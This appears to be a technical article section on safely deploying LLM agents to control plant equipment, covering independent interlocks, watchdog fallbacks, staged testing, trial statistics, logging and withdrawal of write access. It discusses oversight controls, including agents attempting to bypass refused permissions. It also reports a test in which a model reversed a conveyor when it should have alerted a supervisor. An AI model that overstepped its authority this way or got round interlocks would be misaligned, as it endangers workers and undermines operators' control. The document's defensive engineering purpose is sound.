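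### Protection the agent can't change

Interlocks and safety instrumented systems still work when both the agent and the approver are wrong, provided these systems are independent of the control system. On P-101's cooling circuit, the system that stops the compressor should have its own temperature sensor, logic and shutdown switch. If it used the same flow meter as the PLC, one frozen reading could give the PLC, the agent and the safety system the same wrong value.

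The agent must also be unable to change a trip limit, bypass an interlock or restart the compressor after a trip. It shouldn't be able to get a limit changed through an ordinary work order either. A draft work order to "raise the compressor trip to 95 °C to avoid false alarms" needs the plant's formal safety review, even if the change seems sensible.

Safety systems can fail too, and an unreliable agent means they have to act more often. Suppose the compressor shutdown fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If cooling fails once in ten years, the compressor keeps running without cooling about once in 1,000 years. If the agent's mistakes cause a cooling failure every year, this happens about once in 100 years, roughly ten times as often, even though the shutdown is as reliable as before.

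The safety system won't prevent a spoiled batch or a high electricity bill, and its intervention can be costly because stopping the compressor halts production. Engineers sometimes bypass an interlock during maintenance to test it. The software should withdraw the agent's write access to the equipment while the bypass is active.

### When the model is slow, unavailable or updated

If the model stops responding, the simplest fallback is for the PLC to keep the last setpoint, but this is not always safe. If the agent lowers the flow to 42 m³ per hour on a cool night and its network connection fails at 05:00, the PLC would hold that setpoint through a hot afternoon, and the compressor could overheat and trip.

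Engineers can prevent this with a watchdog, a timer in the PLC that the agent's software resets by sending a regular signal. If no signal arrives for 30 minutes, the PLC returns the flow to a default of 50 cubic metres per hour, perhaps changing it by 1 cubic metre per hour each minute to avoid a sudden change. The right default depends on the equipment, and for a reactor it may be a controlled shutdown.

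A watchdog detects only that a server has stopped sending its signal, and a server can keep sending it while the model produces nonsense. The plant therefore needs additional triggers for fallback. The table shows fallbacks that ordinary software can carry out without the model.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The model answers after its readings have expired | The software discards the proposal |
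| The model or network is unavailable | The PLC moves to the default after a set time |
| The agent stops halfway through a pump changeover | The PLC completes or reverses the changeover by fixed rules |
| Several proposals in a row fail their checks | The software blocks further writes and alerts the operator |
| The supplier changes the model | The software blocks writes until the new version passes the plant's tests |

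Staff also need to be able to do the agent's work themselves. A service that is available 99.5% of the time is unavailable for about 44 hours a year. A network failure that cuts off the agent can also affect the historian and the maintenance system. Switching the agent off for one planned shift a month would show whether the fallback works.

Model updates are harder to notice than outages because the agent keeps answering. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 doctoral thesis by Yuchen Xia, points out that results depend on the particular model and its instructions, and that further training changes a model's behaviour across all inputs. An update that improves diagnoses could therefore make setpoint changes worse. Xia recommends designing agents so that engineers can replace the model without rebuilding the rest. The plant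 still has to repeat its tests after a replacement.

The plant should lock the model version where it can and keep the previous one. A supplier may withdraw an old version, so the final fallback must work without any language model. CISA suggests that plants ask suppliers whether a product can run on site without a constant internet connection, and negotiate contracts that let the operator switch off AI features.

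### From replay to bounded writes

CISA advises plants to start on test equipment, then move to more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then test in production. The sequence below breaks this into smaller steps.

| Stage | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of old data | Diagnoses and proposals for past events | How the process would have responded |
| Mock devices | Tool calls, error messages, retries | Physical behaviour |
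| Simulation | Effects of commands, including during dangerous faults | Anything the simulation leaves out |
| Hardware tests | Timing, controller modes and data types on a real PLC | Noise and wear in the plant |
| Read-only live use | Current data, gaps and network load | How people react to the agent |
| Advice | Whether operators understand proposals and catch errors | Errors in automatic execution |
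| Bounded writes | The whole chain, for one setpoint in a narrow range | Rare events |

Testing an agent on replayed historical data takes few resources, but the agent must not see data from later than the point it has reached in the replay. Löwenmark and colleagues gave their agent vibration data one day at a time, starting 50 days before an analyst's note about a machine and stopping when the agent raised an alarm or reached the date of the note. Data from after a repair could have revealed the answer.

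Scoring a replay also requires knowledge of the machines. A language model judged 71% of the agent's 130 assessments to be at least partly correct. A human analyst who examined the first ten cases accepted two assessments that the model had marked wrong. Both cases involved routine maintenance, which no fault signal could have predicted.

During read-only live use, operators should not see the agent's proposals, so that engineers can compare the proposals with what operators do without them. The agent may be right when the two differ, so an engineer has to examine each difference, ideally after the outcome is known.

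Löwenmark and colleagues propose four levels of assistance for maintenance work, which subdivide the advice stage. At the first level, the agent retrieves past cases and helps manage alarms and reports. At the second, it diagnoses a fault when an analyst asks. At the third, it monitors the data and raises alarms on its own, but an analyst confirms them. At the fourth, it automatically writes maintenance reports for familiar, repetitive faults such as broken sensor cables. Löwenmark and colleagues consider the first level the most mature, and the fourth acceptable only after field tests in which analysts can check the proposed reports.

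Xia's thesis supports limiting agents to advice for now. It describes its systems as assistants that recommend actions, which people can review and override, and all its tests took place in laboratories or other controlled settings. In one test, a conveyor failed to move forward, and the model should have alerted the supervisor. Instead, it ordered the conveyor to run in reverse to clear a possible jam. The idea was plausible, but it could have damaged the conveyor or injured someone working on it.

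Restricting a good agent to advice also has a drawback, because an operator who has to approve every small correction may delay it or stop reading the requests. Bounded writes are easiest to justify for frequent, reversible changes with little possible harm, such as adjusting P-101's flow by up to 2 m³ per hour while an operator is on duty. However, Xia considers conventional PLC control more efficient and reliable for such a simple task, so the agent needs to offer something that PLC logic can't.

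### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent makes 300 setpoint changes in tests without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tests rule out failure rates of 1% or more at 95% confidence. They don't rule out 0.5%, because an agent with that rate would still complete 300 trials without a mistake about 22% of the time. At the same confidence level, the lowest failure rate that clean trials rule out is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

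| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

At 120 commands per shift, a 1% failure rate would mean more than one wrong command each shift. To rule out a rate above 1%, the plant needs 299 trials if none fail and about 475 if one fails. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at ten test commands a day would take 300 days, and a model update during that time would restart the count.

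A small test gives only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Löwenmark and colleagues report one false alarm in 20 cases in which the machines were mostly healthy. That is 5%, but the result is compatible with any long-run rate from about 0.1% to 25%.

The trials must also be independent and representative. Replaying the same ten events 30 times doesn't give 300 independent trials, and 300 trials in winter are weak evidence of how the agent will handle the cooling system in July. A random sample also contains few unusual situations, which matter most.

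In Xia's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o without extra training chose the right command in all the routine cases but in only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors. The published percentages imply 68 routine cases and 32 exceptions. In a plant where exceptions made up 5% of events, the same model would score 97% overall while mishandling most exceptions.

After training on examples from the system, GPT-4o got all 100 cases right. Only 32 of those cases were exceptions, and a perfect score on that many is still consistent with a true failure rate of almost 9%. A plant should therefore count exceptions separately and create more of them in simulation, where a wrong command does no harm.

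### Logs and withdrawing autonomy

CISA recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs with their times. For an agent that proposes commands, the record should also include

- the request, the model version and the instructions,
- each reading with its timestamp and quality code,
- the proposal exactly as the operator saw it,
- the operator's decision and the time it took,
- the command sent, the readback and the later response of the process.

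Software other than the agent should write this record. The plant can also use the record as new replay material when the supplier updates the model. Decision times can show that operators are approving proposals without checking the source readings, for example when an operator approves most proposals in six seconds.

The plant should decide in advance which events end the agent's write access. One serious event should be enough, such as a safety trip after one of the agent's commands, a change to the wrong machine or an attempt to bypass a refused permission. The software should also suspend writes when a required sensor fails, someone changes the PLC's logic, or more proposals are waiting than the operator can check.

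Less serious errors need a limit on their number. Suppose the plant accepts a failure rate of 1%, or three errors in 300 commands on average. If it withdrew access at the eighth error, an agent with that failure rate would lose access in only about 1% of 300-command periods. If the failure rate rose to 3%, the agent would still have about a one-in-three chance of making fewer than eight errors in 300 commands. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but cause more unnecessary withdrawals.

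Withdrawing an agent can mean returning it to giving advice, or to read-only use if its advice has become unreliable, rather than switching it off. Any operator on duty should be able to withdraw its access immediately, without proving that the agent is at fault. Only a designated engineer should restore access, after finding the cause and repeating any tests whose results the fault puts in doubt.
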